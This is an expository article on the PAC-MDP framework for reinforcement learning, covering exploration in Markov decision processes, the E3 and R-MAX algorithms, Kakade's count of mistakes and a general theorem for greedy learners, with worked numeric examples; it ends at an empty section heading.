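# The PAC-MDP framework: when a greedy learning agent is near-optimal on all but finitely many steps

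## Learning to act in an unknown Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents learning from reward. At each step, the agent takes an action, the state of its surroundings changes, and it receives a numerical reward. The agent must learn to collect a lot of reward over time. Theorists use the PAC-MDP framework to prove that a given learning algorithm acts close to optimally on all but a limited number of steps, even though it starts without knowing how its world works. MDP stands for Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of such a world, and PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a phrase from the theory of learning from examples.

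### States, actions and values

Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, define a finite MDP by its S states, A actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. At each step, the agent observes its current state s, chooses an action a, receives a random reward between 0 and 1 with mean R(s,a), and moves to state s′ with probability T(s′|s,a). This repeats forever. "Markov" means that the probabilities of each reward and next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

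A two-state example is enough to show how this works. The states are valley and ridge, the agent can "stay" or "move" in each, and γ = 0.9. The last column lists the optimal action values, which the next paragraphs derive.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | stay | 0.2 | valley | 7.56 |
| Valley | move | 0 | ridge with probability 0.5, otherwise valley | 8.18 |
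| Ridge | stay | 1 | ridge | 10 |
| Ridge | move | 0 | valley | 7.36 |

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value V(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s onwards, $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, so that a reward arriving one step later counts nine tenths as much. An agent that always stays in the valley collects 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.162 and so on, which adds up to 0.2/(1−0.9) = 2. With rewards of at most 1, no policy in any MDP can be worth more than 1/(1−γ), here 10. The action value Q(s,a) is the same quantity when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. A star marks the best achievable values, V* and Q*, and these satisfy the Bellman equation:

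$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, assuming the agent acts optimally from there. On the ridge, staying pays 1 on every step and is worth 10. Moving from the valley is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × V*(valley)), and if moving is the best choice there, V*(valley) = 4.5/0.55 = 8.18. Staying one step first and then moving gives 0.2 + 0.9 × 8.18 = 7.56, so moving is the best choice. The optimal policy gives up a certain 0.2 for an even chance of reaching the ridge, and is worth about four times as much as always staying in the valley.

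Solving by hand works for two states, but the standard method for larger tables is value iteration. It starts with every estimate at zero and repeatedly puts the current estimates into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to get new ones. After one round, the valley's estimates are 0.2 for staying and 0 for moving. After two rounds they are 0.38 and 0.54, so moving now correctly ranks above staying, although its estimate is still far from the true value of 8.18. Jamieson proves in *Course Logistics & MDP Fundamentals*, from his University of Washington lectures, that each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. The error after k rounds is therefore at most 10 × 0.9^k here, which falls below 0.1 at round 44.

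An agent acts greedily when it takes the action with the highest current estimate. Acting greedily on the true Q* is optimal. If the agent instead uses estimates that are all within η of Q*, the greedy policy can lose up to 2η/(1−γ), which is 20η in this world, because the agent may make the same small mistake at every step.

The quantity 1/(1−γ) is also called the effective horizon. For γ = 0.9 it is 10, and a reward ten steps ahead is discounted to about a third of its value. Kearns and Singh (2002) show in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* that, when rewards are at most 1, ignoring everything beyond $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)}$ steps changes no value by more than ε. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is about 46 steps.

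### One unbroken run of experience

All of this is planning, where the table is known and the only difficulty is computation. The learner in a PAC-MDP problem knows S, A and γ and has to find out the rest by acting. It therefore has to choose between exploiting, which means taking the action that currently looks best, and exploring, which means taking another action for the information it may bring. Kearns and Singh put this choice at the centre of the subject.

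A purely greedy agent can fail even in the valley. Suppose it starts there, tries each action once, and then acts greedily on the results. Staying gives a reward of 0.2. Moving gives no reward and, with probability one half, leaves the agent where it was. If that happens, the agent estimates that moving is useless and stays forever, for a value of 2 instead of the 8.18 available. It never corrects the estimate, because it could only do so with data from moving.

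The difficulty of the problem depends on how the agent may gather data. The headings of an annotated bibliography, *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, distinguish three settings. With a generative model, or simulator, the agent can request a sample from any state and action. With resets, it can return to a starting state. With a single thread of experience, it can do neither, so it must reach a distant state to learn about it. PAC-MDP theory assumes a single thread of experience with no separate training period, so the agent's performance counts while it is learning.

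Older theory gave only weak guarantees in this setting. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, adjusts a table of action values after each step. These values converge to the optimal ones if the agent visits every state infinitely often. Kearns and Singh point out that this result specifies no strategy for ensuring those visits. It also gives no number of steps after which the agent acts well.

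### Why occasional random actions are not enough

The common practical remedy is to act greedily most of the time and at random with some small probability β. The agent in the valley will then eventually reach the ridge by chance. In some other environments, random exploration takes far longer to succeed than the size of the problem would suggest.

The standard example is the key-lock chain, or combination lock. Langford's *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* describes it as a row of states in which one action leads to the next state and every other action leads back to the beginning, with the only reward at the far end. Take 20 states and 2 actions, with a reward of 1 for the correct action in the last state. An agent that has never seen a reward has no reason to prefer either action, so suppose it flips a coin in each state. To get the reward it needs 20 correct flips in a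 row, which has probability 1/2^20, so it needs 1,048,576 attempts on average. Most attempts end after a step or two, and the expected wait is 2,097,150 steps. Adding a twenty-first state roughly doubles the wait.

Breaking ties at random is the favourable case. If ties go to the action that resets, or if that action gives a small reward so that the estimates come to favour it, greedy choice works against the agent. *Efficient Exploration*, a set of Technion lecture notes, shows this for a chain due to Whitehead, in which an agent that takes the correct action with only a small probability p in each of N states needs (1/p)^N attempts in expectation. At β = 0.1 the correct action comes up one time in twenty, so the 20-state lock takes about 10^26 attempts. Langford states a general theorem that there are MDPs in which β-greedy exploration needs, with probability at least one half, on the order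 of A^S exploratory steps to find a near-optimal policy. Tuning β does not help, since any greedy step undoes the progress made so far. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (Liu and Brunskill, 2018) concludes that β-greedy is no better here than acting entirely at random, and probably worse.

An agent that records the outcome of each action and prefers untried actions never repeats an action it has seen fail. Every unsuccessful attempt therefore ends with a new wrong action, and an attempt that fails in state k takes k steps. The lock has 20 wrong actions, so the failures take at most 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps in total, and the successful attempt takes another 20. The agent reaches the reward within 230 steps, compared with two million for the random agent. The number of steps it needs grows with the square of the chain's length, while the random agent's doubles with every added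 state. Koehler (2026), in *Markov Decision Processes and Value Iteration*, draws the same lesson from the lock, that an efficient agent has to remember which actions caused resets.

The real problem is harder than this calculation suggests, for two reasons. First, the lock is deterministic, so one failure is enough to rule out an action. Where outcomes are random, as in the valley, the agent has to try an action many times before a run of failures is good evidence against it, and the theory has to include a bound on how many. Second, the agent has to reach the states where it needs to try actions. In a bandit problem, which is an MDP with a single state, the agent can try each action about 1/ε² times and keep the best. Jamieson describes this method in *Online Reinforcement Learning*, then asks why it fails in an MDP. In the lock, the agent must take 14 correct actions before it can test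 one in state 15. It has to use what it has already learned to reach the states it hasn't learned about, so exploration is itself a planning problem. PAC-MDP algorithms mostly get greedy agents to explore this way by keeping the estimates for untried actions high.

Random exploration works in many MDPs, and Liu and Brunskill identify one reason. An MDP's actions are locally symmetric if, for any two states, the actions leading from the first to the second can be matched one-to-one with actions that lead back with the same probabilities. A random walk in such an MDP behaves like a random walk on an undirected graph, where no state is exponentially hard to reach. Most grid mazes have this property. The lock is about as far from it as possible, since one wrong step undoes any number of right ones. We usually don't know in advance whether an application is more like a maze or a lock, which is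 why we want a guarantee that covers every MDP. The lock is still used to test exploration, for example in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

### Probably, approximately, and on how many steps

In the valley, ten attempts to move will all fail about once in a thousand runs, and an agent that has seen this has good reason to think that moving is useless. The guarantee is therefore only "probably" correct, and may fail with some small probability δ, which the user chooses. It is also only "approximately" correct, because any finite number of attempts leaves some uncertainty about whether the true chance is 0.5 or 0.49, so the agent can aim only to come within a margin ε of the best achievable value. A smaller ε or δ requires more experience. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if the experience it needs grows no faster than a polynomial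 in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1−γ), which rules out exponential growth such as A^S.

Valiant's original PAC model of 1984 has a learning phase, in which errors don't count, and then judges the result. A single run of experience has no such boundary, and no algorithm can guarantee in general that the agent will act well after a fixed deadline, such as a million steps. Suppose the agent enters some region of the world with probability one in a million on each step, whatever it does. It may first arrive there at step three million, having had no chance to learn about the region. But it learns something on every step it spends there, so the total number of badly chosen steps can be bounded even though their timing cannot. Strehl and colleagues therefore bound the number of bad timesteps, but not when they occur or how badly the agent acts on them.

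A more ambitious goal is an agent that explores optimally, collecting the most reward averaged over a known prior distribution of possible worlds. Strehl and colleagues set this goal aside as extremely difficult and tractable only in highly specialised cases. They instead count the steps on which the agent is not near-optimal.

Counting an agent's mistakes requires a definition of a mistake. Kearns and Singh observe that an agent judged on its discounted return from the first step could never make up for its early errors, since early rewards carry nearly all the weight. They propose judging it at each step as though time restarted in its current state. A step is then a mistake if the agent's expected discounted reward from its current state falls more than ε short of the best achievable from that state.

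A running example has S = 10, A = 2, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, with rewards between 0 and 1. It has 20 state-action pairs and 200 transition probabilities to learn. No value exceeds 10, so the agent has to come within one hundredth of the largest possible value, in at least 19 runs out of 20. One world of this size is a ten-state lock. If the reward sends the agent back to the start, the best policy is worth 0.59 there, and an agent that never opens the lock makes a mistake every time it is at the start. An agent that chose actions by coin flip would open the lock in about 2,000 steps, so the example is too easy to test exploration and is useful mainly for arithmetic.

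The same arithmetic shows how much the choice of γ and ε determines before any learning starts. If the lock had 24 states, the best policy would be worth only 0.096 at the start, which is less than ε, so an agent that took the wrong action there forever would be counted as making no mistakes.

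## 1994 to 2003: the first polynomial guarantees and the counting of mistakes

The convergence theorem for Q-learning left two questions open: how the agent should explore, and how long it takes to act well. Kearns and Singh list several results that answer the exploration question, but only in the limit. Singh and colleagues found exploration rules under which Q-learning visits every state infinitely often and still ends up acting greedily. Gullapalli and Barto proved that an agent that estimates a model of the world and plans with it converges to the best policy, again provided that it explores forever. These theorems do not limit how long the agent can act badly. They apply equally to an agent that starts Q-learning at once and to one that first acts at random for a trillion steps.

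### Learning with a reset button

Fiechter (1994), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a finite guarantee by making the problem easier. His agent always starts in the same state and can reset to it at any moment. After enough practice it must, with probability at least 1−δ, output a policy whose expected value from the start state is within ε of optimal. Fiechter's algorithm does this in time polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/(1−γ) and the largest reward.

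This definition stays close to Valiant's PAC model, where the learner's examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution. With a reset, each attempt under a given policy is also an independent sample, so the agent can estimate a policy's value by running it repeatedly. In the running example, returns lie between 0 and 10. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean, shows that about 74,000 attempts are enough to estimate one policy's value to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The same number would be enough in a world with a million states. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, add that with resets an agent can find a near-optimal policy from an amount of experience that does not grow with the number of states, which is impossible in general without resets.

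Resets also let the agent start again if its first action happens to lead to a poor half of the world with no way back.

### E3: explore or exploit

Kearns and Singh presented their algorithm E3, short for Explicit Explore or Exploit, in 1998 and published the full analysis in 2002. E3 was the first algorithm with a polynomial guarantee for general MDPs in a single thread of experience, without the reset that earlier work had assumed.

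An E3 agent counts how often each action has led from each state to each other state, and uses these frequencies to estimate the transition probabilities. A state becomes "known" once the agent has tried each of its actions m times, where m is large enough to make the estimates reliable. In an unknown state the agent takes whichever action it has tried least often there, which Kearns and Singh call balanced wandering. Each state becomes known after at most mA steps of wandering in it, so after SAm such steps every state is known.

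When the agent arrives in a known state, it builds a partial model, the induced MDP, from the known states alone. In this model, every transition out of the known states leads to one extra state that gives no reward and has no exit. The agent then solves two planning problems on the model, each with a horizon of H steps.

1. The exploitation policy collects the most reward in the induced MDP.
2. The exploration policy has the highest chance of reaching the extra state within H steps. The agent finds it by planning on the same model with the rewards changed, so that only the extra state pays.

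If the exploitation policy comes close to the best achievable value, the agent follows that policy. Otherwise it follows the exploration policy for H steps and goes back to balanced wandering as soon as it reaches an unknown state.

In the valley and ridge example, suppose that the agent knows the valley well but has seen the ridge only a few times. In the induced MDP, staying in the valley gives a reward of 0.2 a step, and moving leads half the time to the extra state, where there is no reward. The best exploitation policy is to stay, which has a value of 2, far below the 8.18 available in the true MDP. The best exploration policy is to move, which almost certainly takes the agent out of the valley within 46 steps, so the agent moves.

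The proof that this procedure works in every MDP uses two lemmas. The simulation lemma of Kearns and Singh bounds the effect of errors in the agent's estimates. If the transition probabilities and mean rewards of two MDPs differ by at most α, and α is of the order of (ε/(SHG))², then every policy's H-step values in the two MDPs differ by at most ε. Here G is the largest possible H-step return.

The proof separates rare transitions, whose probability is below some small β, from common ones. A state has at most S successors, so the agent takes a rare transition within H steps with probability at most βSH, and the runs that contain one add at most βSHG to the value. On the other runs, an error of α in a probability of at least β is a relative error of at most α/β, and over H steps these errors can multiply up to a factor of (1+α/β)^H. Choosing β = √α makes both effects roughly proportional to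 √α, and the condition on α follows. The required precision therefore grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the horizon.

The explore-or-exploit lemma guarantees that at least one of the agent's two policies is useful. The expected return of the best H-step policy in the true MDP is the sum of what it earns on runs that stay inside the known states and on runs that leave them. On the runs that stay inside, the policy earns the same amount in the induced MDP, because the two MDPs are identical there. So if every policy in the induced MDP falls more than α short of the optimum, the runs that leave must contribute at least α, and since each returns at most G, their total probability is at least α/G. In *Reinforcement Learning on MDPs*, Langford writes this as one inequality for rewards of at most 1: the optimal return is no more than the best return inside the known states plus H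 times the best chance of leaving them.

Kearns and Singh apply the lemma with α = ε/2. In the running example this gives each attempt to explore at least a 0.5% chance of success, so the agent may need some 200 attempts of 46 steps to reach an unknown state once. It must reach one at most SAm times. The largest factor in the bound is m. Estimating a probability to within α takes about 1/α² trials, so m is of the order of (SHG/ε)^4, and the whole bound is of the order of (SHG/ε)^5 steps, treating the number of actions as a constant. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this is about 2 × 10^23 steps for the running example, which would take six and a half million years at a billion steps a second. Kearns and Singh say they made no serious attempt to tighten the bound and expect practical versions to do much better.

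As described so far, the agent needs to know the optimal value to tell whether its exploitation policy is good enough. Kearns and Singh remove this requirement by having the agent first compute its best chance of reaching an unknown state. If that chance exceeds ε/(2G), the agent explores. Otherwise, the lemma guarantees that the exploitation policy is near-optimal. The drawback is that the agent explores everything it can reach in reasonable time before it exploits.

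The theorem comes in two versions. In the discounted version, the agent halts once it has found a good enough exploitation policy, and outputs that policy together with its current state. The theorem guarantees that the policy is near-optimal only from that state.

Without discounting, the agent must achieve a high average reward over a continuing run. Kearns and Singh illustrate the difficulty with a world of two states and one action. One state gives no reward, and on each step there the agent has a small probability Δ of moving to the other, which gives a large reward forever. Even an agent that knew this world completely would wait about 1/Δ steps before its average reward started to rise. Kearns and Singh therefore compare the agent only with policies that "mix" within a given time, meaning that their average return settles near its long-run level by then.

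### R-MAX: one policy for both jobs

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) wanted an algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games, in which an opponent also acts and the next state depends on both moves. An ordinary MDP is the special case where the opponent has only one move. They doubted that E3 could extend to these games, because an opponent may keep an agent that decides to explore among the known states. Their algorithm, R-MAX, plans on a single optimistic model, without explicitly deciding whether to explore.

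The extra state gives no reward in E3's model, but in R-MAX's model it gives the largest possible reward on every step, forever. At the start, every action in every state of R-MAX's model leads to this fictitious state with certainty. Once the agent has tried an action in a state often enough, the observed frequencies replace the fictitious transition. The agent always follows the best policy for its current model.

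In the discounted valley, when the valley is known and the ridge unknown, moving leads half the time to a fictitious state worth 10. Moving is therefore worth 8.18 in the model, so the R-MAX agent moves without needing a separate plan for exploring. If the reward for staying in the valley rises from 0.2 to 0.9, staying is worth 9, and moving is worth at most 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9) = 8.55, even if the ridge gives the maximum reward forever. The R-MAX agent then correctly stays in the valley and never learns about the ridge. An E3 agent that did not know the optimal value would move anyway, because it has a good chance of reaching an unknown state.

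Brafman and Tennenholtz prove an implicit explore-or-exploit lemma. For any α, either the R-MAX policy earns an average reward within α of the optimum over the next H steps, or it tries an unknown action in that time with probability at least α divided by the maximum reward. The agent doesn't know which will happen, and in a game this depends partly on the opponent. To stop the agent from learning anything new, the opponent has to keep it among known states, where the model is accurate and the agent earns what the model predicted. That prediction is at least the optimal value, because the fictitious state can only raise the model's estimates.

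The resulting theorem is about average reward, as in the undiscounted version of E3. With probability at least 1−δ, after polynomially many steps, the agent's average reward is within 2ε of that of the best policy that mixes in a given time. The agent may earn very little while it is learning, so the proof adds enough good phases afterwards to raise the average. If learning takes L phases and rewards are at most 1, about L/ε further phases are enough.

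Optimism was already in use when Brafman and Tennenholtz gave a proof to justify it. Sutton's Dyna used an exploration bonus in 1990, and Kaelbling's interval estimation favoured actions with uncertain payoffs. A 1996 survey listed the approach under "Ad-Hoc Techniques". Brafman and Tennenholtz's agent has to know the maximum reward in advance. They believed this assumption could be removed but did not justify that belief.

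### Counting the mistakes

E3's discounted guarantee applies to the policy the agent outputs when it stops, and R-MAX's applies to long-run average reward. In his doctoral thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade (2003) instead counts the steps on which the agent itself fails to act near-optimally.

For this he needs the value of an algorithm, as opposed to the value of a fixed policy. Write c_t for everything that has happened up to step t, including the current state s_t. A learning algorithm is a rule that turns any such history into an action. Its value V^A(c_t) is the expected discounted reward that it will collect from step t onwards, given that history and allowing for whatever it will learn on the way. Step t is a mistake if

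$$V^{A}(c_t) < V^*(s_t) - \epsilon$$

and the sample complexity of exploration is the number of mistakes in an endless run. Under this definition a mistake is a property of the agent's whole plan and not of a single action. An agent in the valley that is going to stay for one step and then behave optimally has a value of 7.56 against 8.18, which is a mistake for ε = 0.1 but not for ε = 1. An agent that takes the best action now is also making a mistake if it is about to act badly enough on the following steps.

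Strehl and Littman use this count of mistakes to define PAC-MDP formally. With probability at least 1−δ, an algorithm must keep both the number of mistakes and the computation per step within polynomial bounds. Without the limit on computation, an agent could save experience by solving an intractable planning problem on every step.

Kakade proves that a slightly modified R-MAX meets the bound on mistakes. Rescale returns so that every H-step value lies between 0 and 1. Let M be the true world and K the set of known states. The induced MDP M_K is identical to M on K, and pays a reward of 1 on every step, forever, as soon as the agent leaves K. For any policy π, and from any state,

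$$V^{\pi}_{M_K} \ge V^{\pi}_{M} \qquad\text{and}\qquad V^{\pi}_{M} \ge V^{\pi}_{M_K} - \Pr[\pi \text{ leaves } K \text{ within } H \text{ steps}]$$

The proof compares M and M_K one step at a time. As long as a run stays inside K, the rewards are the same in both. Once the run has left K, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step in M_K and between 0 and 1 in M. So at each step the expected reward in M_K is at least as high as in M, and exceeds it by at most the probability that the agent has left K by then. Averaging over the H steps gives both inequalities.

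Now let π̂ be the best policy in M_K, let π* be the best policy in M, and let P be the probability that π̂ leaves K within H steps. Then

$$V^{\hat\pi}_{M} \;\ge\; V^{\hat\pi}_{M_K} - P \;\ge\; V^{\pi^*}_{M_K} - P \;\ge\; V^{\pi^*}_{M} - P$$

The outer steps use the two inequalities, and the middle step holds because π̂ is the best policy in M_K. The agent only has an estimate of M_K, which adds another ε to its loss if the estimate is good enough. So on every step, the agent either is within 2ε of optimal or has a chance greater than ε of leaving K within H steps.

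The explore-or-exploit lemma for E3 shows that a useful policy exists, and E3 then switches between two policies. Kakade's chain of inequalities is about the one policy the agent follows, so it applies directly to the value of the algorithm. Kakade gives this as his reason for working with R-MAX. He also conjectures that a straightforward variant of E3 would have a larger bound.

In some stretches of H steps, the agent has a chance greater than ε of reaching an unknown state and trying one of its actions. This can happen at most SAm times, because by then the agent has tried every action m times in every state. There are therefore at most about SAm/ε such stretches and SAmH/ε mistakes, up to logarithms.

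It remains to choose m. Brafman and Tennenholtz had already sharpened the simulation lemma by exchanging one world's transition probabilities for the other's one step at a time, which shows that errors of order ε/(SH) in each probability are harmless. Kakade asks only that the errors for a given state and action add up to at most ε/H over all next states. Bounding each of the S probabilities separately would take about S²H²/ε² trials to ensure this. He shows with a finer argument that about SH²/ε² trials are enough. The total is then of the order of

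$$\frac{S^2 A H^3}{\epsilon^3}$$

times logarithmic factors. For the running example, with H = 46 and ε rescaled to 0.01, that is about 2 × 10^13 mistakes, ten orders of magnitude below the figure for E3. Nearly all of the gain comes from m. Up to constants and logarithms, E3's analysis requires about 4 × 10^18 trials of each action in this example, and Kakade's about 2 × 10^8. The formula in the original R-MAX paper gives about 6 × 10^15 for the same figures. These are all worst-case numbers.

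Kakade's bound on the number of mistakes does not depend on the length of the run, so the share of steps on which the agent acts badly shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. The limit on planning does not depend on the length of the run either, because the agent recomputes its policy only when a state becomes known, which happens at most S times. On all other steps it looks up the action in a table.

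The bound on mistakes is much lower in deterministic worlds, where a single trial of each action is enough and every planned escape succeeds. The agent makes at most SAH mistakes, which is 800 for the 20-state lock with H = 20, compared with the 230 steps from the direct count. In general MDPs, Kakade's lower bound grows only linearly with S, which left open whether an agent needs an accurate model of its world at all.

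### What counts as success

The four papers use different criteria, and "polynomial" means something different in each.

| | What has to be near-optimal | From which state | Must the agent know that it has finished? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiechter | The policy that the agent outputs | A fixed start state, with resets | Yes |
| E3, discounted | The policy that the agent outputs | The state in which it halts | Yes |
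| E3, average reward | The reward collected over the run | Any, compared with policies that mix in time | No |
| R-MAX | The expected average reward over the run | Any, compared with policies that mix in time | No |
| Kakade | The agent's own future behaviour, on all but a bounded number of steps | Every state it visits, at the time of the visit | No |

E3's discounted criterion is the closest to Fiechter's. Strehl and Littman (2005), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation*, explain that E3 doesn't need the reset because some state recurs many times in any long enough run and can be treated afterward as a start state. Kakade's criterion is stricter, since E3 has to act well from only one state, while an agent that meets Kakade's criterion acts well from all the states it visits, apart from a bounded number of mistakes. Kakade's criterion is also more general, and he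 points out that his bound implies a guarantee about average reward under suitable mixing assumptions if the agent runs long enough.

Kakade's agent does not have to know when it has learned enough, which Strehl and Littman regard as a real difference from Valiant's model. An agent that must know this may have to estimate the value of its own policy, which can complicate the algorithm, as it does in E3 with its two planning problems. The estimate is unnecessary if only the agent's behaviour matters. Where learning and use are separate, as for a robot that trains in a laboratory before anyone relies on it, Strehl and Littman recommend Fiechter's criterion or that of Kearns and Singh.

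Kakade's bound does not limit when the mistakes happen, because the agent may first reach an unfamiliar region at any time. No deadline D that depends only on S, A, ε, δ and γ can hold in every world. For any such D, there is a world where the agent starts in a state that it leaves with probability 1/D on each step, and then enters a ten-state lock that it has never seen. In about 37% of runs the agent is still waiting after D steps, so its mistakes in the lock come after the deadline.

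Fiechter avoids this problem because his agent's policy has to be near-optimal only from the start state, and a region that the agent almost never reaches from there adds almost nothing to the value. E3's discounted version avoids it by halting.

Learning theory already had a model that limits how many errors a learner makes but not when it makes them. In Littlestone's mistake-bound model, from the late 1980s, a learner predicts the label of each example in a sequence and is told the correct label after each prediction. Suppose that one of 1,024 candidate rules is correct. A learner that always predicts with the majority of the remaining rules eliminates at least half of them with every error, so it makes at most ten errors, whatever the order of the examples. An adversary can delay these errors for as long as it likes by holding back the examples that would cause them. *Expected Mistake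 Bound Model for On-Line Reinforcement Learning* (Fiechter, 1997) applied this way of counting to reinforcement learning, with trials that each began from a fixed start state. Kakade's definition also counts mistakes, but it doesn't require the learner to be reset to a start state.

Reinforcement learning is harder than Littlestone's setting because an agent in an MDP is never told when it makes a mistake, whereas Littlestone's learner is told immediately. Whether a step was a mistake depends on V*, which the agent does not know. Kakade's proof therefore bounds the number of mistakes by counting the agent's arrivals in states outside the known set, which the agent can observe.

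## 2006 to 2009: the general theorem and its three conditions

One step in Kakade's chain of inequalities requires the agent to follow the best policy of its optimistic model, as R-MAX does, so the agent must solve the model again whenever a state becomes known. Learners that use less computation, such as Q-learning, don't do this. Q-learning adjusts one entry of its table per step, and the entries need not together form the solution of any model, so Kakade's argument does not cover learners like it.

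*Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2012), which first appeared in 2006, presents two algorithms that revise a single action value per step. Strehl, Li and Littman proved a general proposition about greedy learners, so they only had to check its conditions for each algorithm. In 2009, Strehl and colleagues restated the proposition with a weaker optimism condition and a more flexible count, and used it to analyse R-MAX and a model-free algorithm, Delayed Q-learning. Both versions require the agent's value estimates to be high enough and roughly accurate for the policy it actually follows, but that policy no longer has to be optimal in any model.

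### Known pairs and the imaginary world

A greedy algorithm keeps an estimate Q_t(s,a) for every state-action pair and always takes the action with the highest estimate in its current state. V_t(s) is the highest estimate in state s just before the t-th action, and the greedy policy π_t takes the action with that estimate in every state s. The agent follows π_t until an estimate changes.

The known set K_t contains the state-action pairs that the analysis treats as well enough learned at time t. The person writing the proof chooses K_t, but it may depend only on what happened before step t. It may change only after a step on which an estimate changes or an escape event occurs (the agent takes an action outside the set).

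The known state-action MDP, written $M_{K_t}$, is an imaginary MDP built from the true MDP M, the set of known state-action pairs, and the agent's table of action-value estimates Q_t. Known pairs keep their true rewards and transition probabilities. Each unknown pair (s,a) leads to its own extra state, which the agent can never leave. The agent receives a reward of (1−γ)Q_t(s,a) when it takes a in s and on every step after that. The discounted sum of these rewards is Q_t(s,a), so the value of an unknown pair in $M_{K_t}$ equals the agent's current estimate.

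Suppose the agent is in the valley, with γ = 0.9, and has learned both valley actions but has never been on the ridge. Its estimates for the ridge are still 10, the highest possible value. In the imaginary world, the valley works as it really does, and any action on the ridge gives a reward of 1 on every step from then on. If the agent had already lowered its estimate for a ridge action to 6 while the pair was still unknown, that action would give 0.6 per step. In Kakade's version, the reward would be 1 per step in both cases. Basing the reward on the agent's own estimate accommodates learners that lower their estimates gradually, before a pair counts as known.

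### What the theorem states

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let Vmax ≤ 1/(1−γ) be an upper bound on both the optimal values and the agent's estimates. Suppose that for every ε and δ, with probability at least 1−δ, a greedy algorithm and some choice of known sets satisfy three conditions for all states s and timesteps t.

1. Optimism: $V_t(s) \ge V^*(s) - \epsilon$.
2. Accuracy: $V_t(s) - V^{\pi_t}_{M_{K_t}}(s) \le \epsilon$.
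3. Learning complexity: the number of changes to the estimates plus the number of escape events in the whole run is at most ζ(ε,δ).

Then, with probability at least 1−2δ, the agent's behaviour is within 4ε of optimal from its current state on all but

$$O\left(\frac{V_{\max}\,\zeta(\epsilon,\delta)}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\,\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)}\right)$$

timesteps.

Optimism limits how far the agent can underrate a state. Accuracy limits how far it can overrate its own policy, but it measures the policy's value in the imaginary world, where an unknown action is defined to be worth the agent's estimate. The agent's estimates for unknown actions can therefore be very wrong without violating accuracy, and learning complexity limits how often the agent can act on them.

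The numbers of states and actions affect the bound only through ζ, so the theorem reduces the question of whether an algorithm is PAC-MDP to whether ζ is polynomial (the limit on computation is a separate matter). The conditions must hold at every step of an endless run, but the estimates change at most ζ times, so a proof for a particular algorithm needs to cover only a limited number of tables.

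### The proof

Fix the history c_t up to step t, and let s_t be the current state. As in Kakade's definition of a mistake, $V^A(c_t)$ is the value of the agent's own future behaviour. Let $V^A(c_t,H)$ count only the next H steps, with

$$H = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)}$$

Let W be the event that, within those H steps, the agent changes an estimate or escapes from K_t. The core of the proof is a chain of five inequalities:

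$$
\begin{aligned}
V^A(c_t) &\ge V^A(c_t,H)\\
&\ge V^{\pi_t}_{M_{K_t}}(s_t,H) - 2V_{\max}\Pr(W)\\
&\ge V^{\pi_t}_{M_{K_t}}(s_t) - \epsilon - 2V_{\max}\Pr(W)\\
&\ge V_t(s_t) - 2\epsilon - 2V_{\max}\Pr(W)\\
&\ge V^*(s_t) - 3\epsilon - 2V_{\max}\Pr(W)
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line holds because rewards are never negative, so ignoring everything after step H can only lower the total.

The line below it moves from the true world to the imaginary one. This step compares the agent's run in the true world with a run of its current greedy policy π_t in the imaginary world, using the same random draws wherever the two worlds agree. Until W happens, the agent's table is unchanged, so it still follows π_t. It has also tried only known pairs, so both worlds have given the same rewards and next states. If W does not happen within H steps, the two runs collect the same reward. If it does, they collect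 the same reward up to that point. After that, the agent collects at least zero, so it falls behind by at most what the imaginary run can still collect.

Strehl and colleagues prove in a separate lemma that this remaining amount is at most 2Vmax. The factor of 2 arises because a run in the imaginary world can collect true rewards inside the known set, worth at most Vmax on average, and then one estimate, which is also at most Vmax. For example, suppose a state's only action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a dead end with no rewards. No policy is worth more than 1, so Vmax = 1 is a valid bound, and an agent that has never seen the dead end may estimate its value at 1. If the action is known and the dead end is not, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the first state's value in the imaginary world is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

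The doubling is unnecessary when no bound tighter than Vmax = 1/(1−γ) is available. Every reward in the imaginary world is then still at most 1, so no value there exceeds 1/(1−γ). *A Hybrid PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Zehfroosh and Tanner, 2020) includes this simpler bound as a lemma.

The third line extends the horizon from H steps to infinity, which adds an error of at most ε by the cut-off lemma of Kearns and Singh. The fourth line uses the accuracy condition and the fifth uses optimism. Together they replace the fact, used in Kakade's proof, that the policy is the best one in the model. Both lines use their conditions only in the current state, although the theorem assumes them in every state.

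If Pr(W) is below ε/(2Vmax), the last term is less than ε and the agent is within 4ε of optimal, however much of the world is still unknown. For example, the R-MAX agent that earns 0.9 per step by staying in the valley never moves or changes its table again. Pr(W) is therefore zero, and the agent's behaviour is optimal even though it knows nothing about the ridge.

### Counting the risky steps

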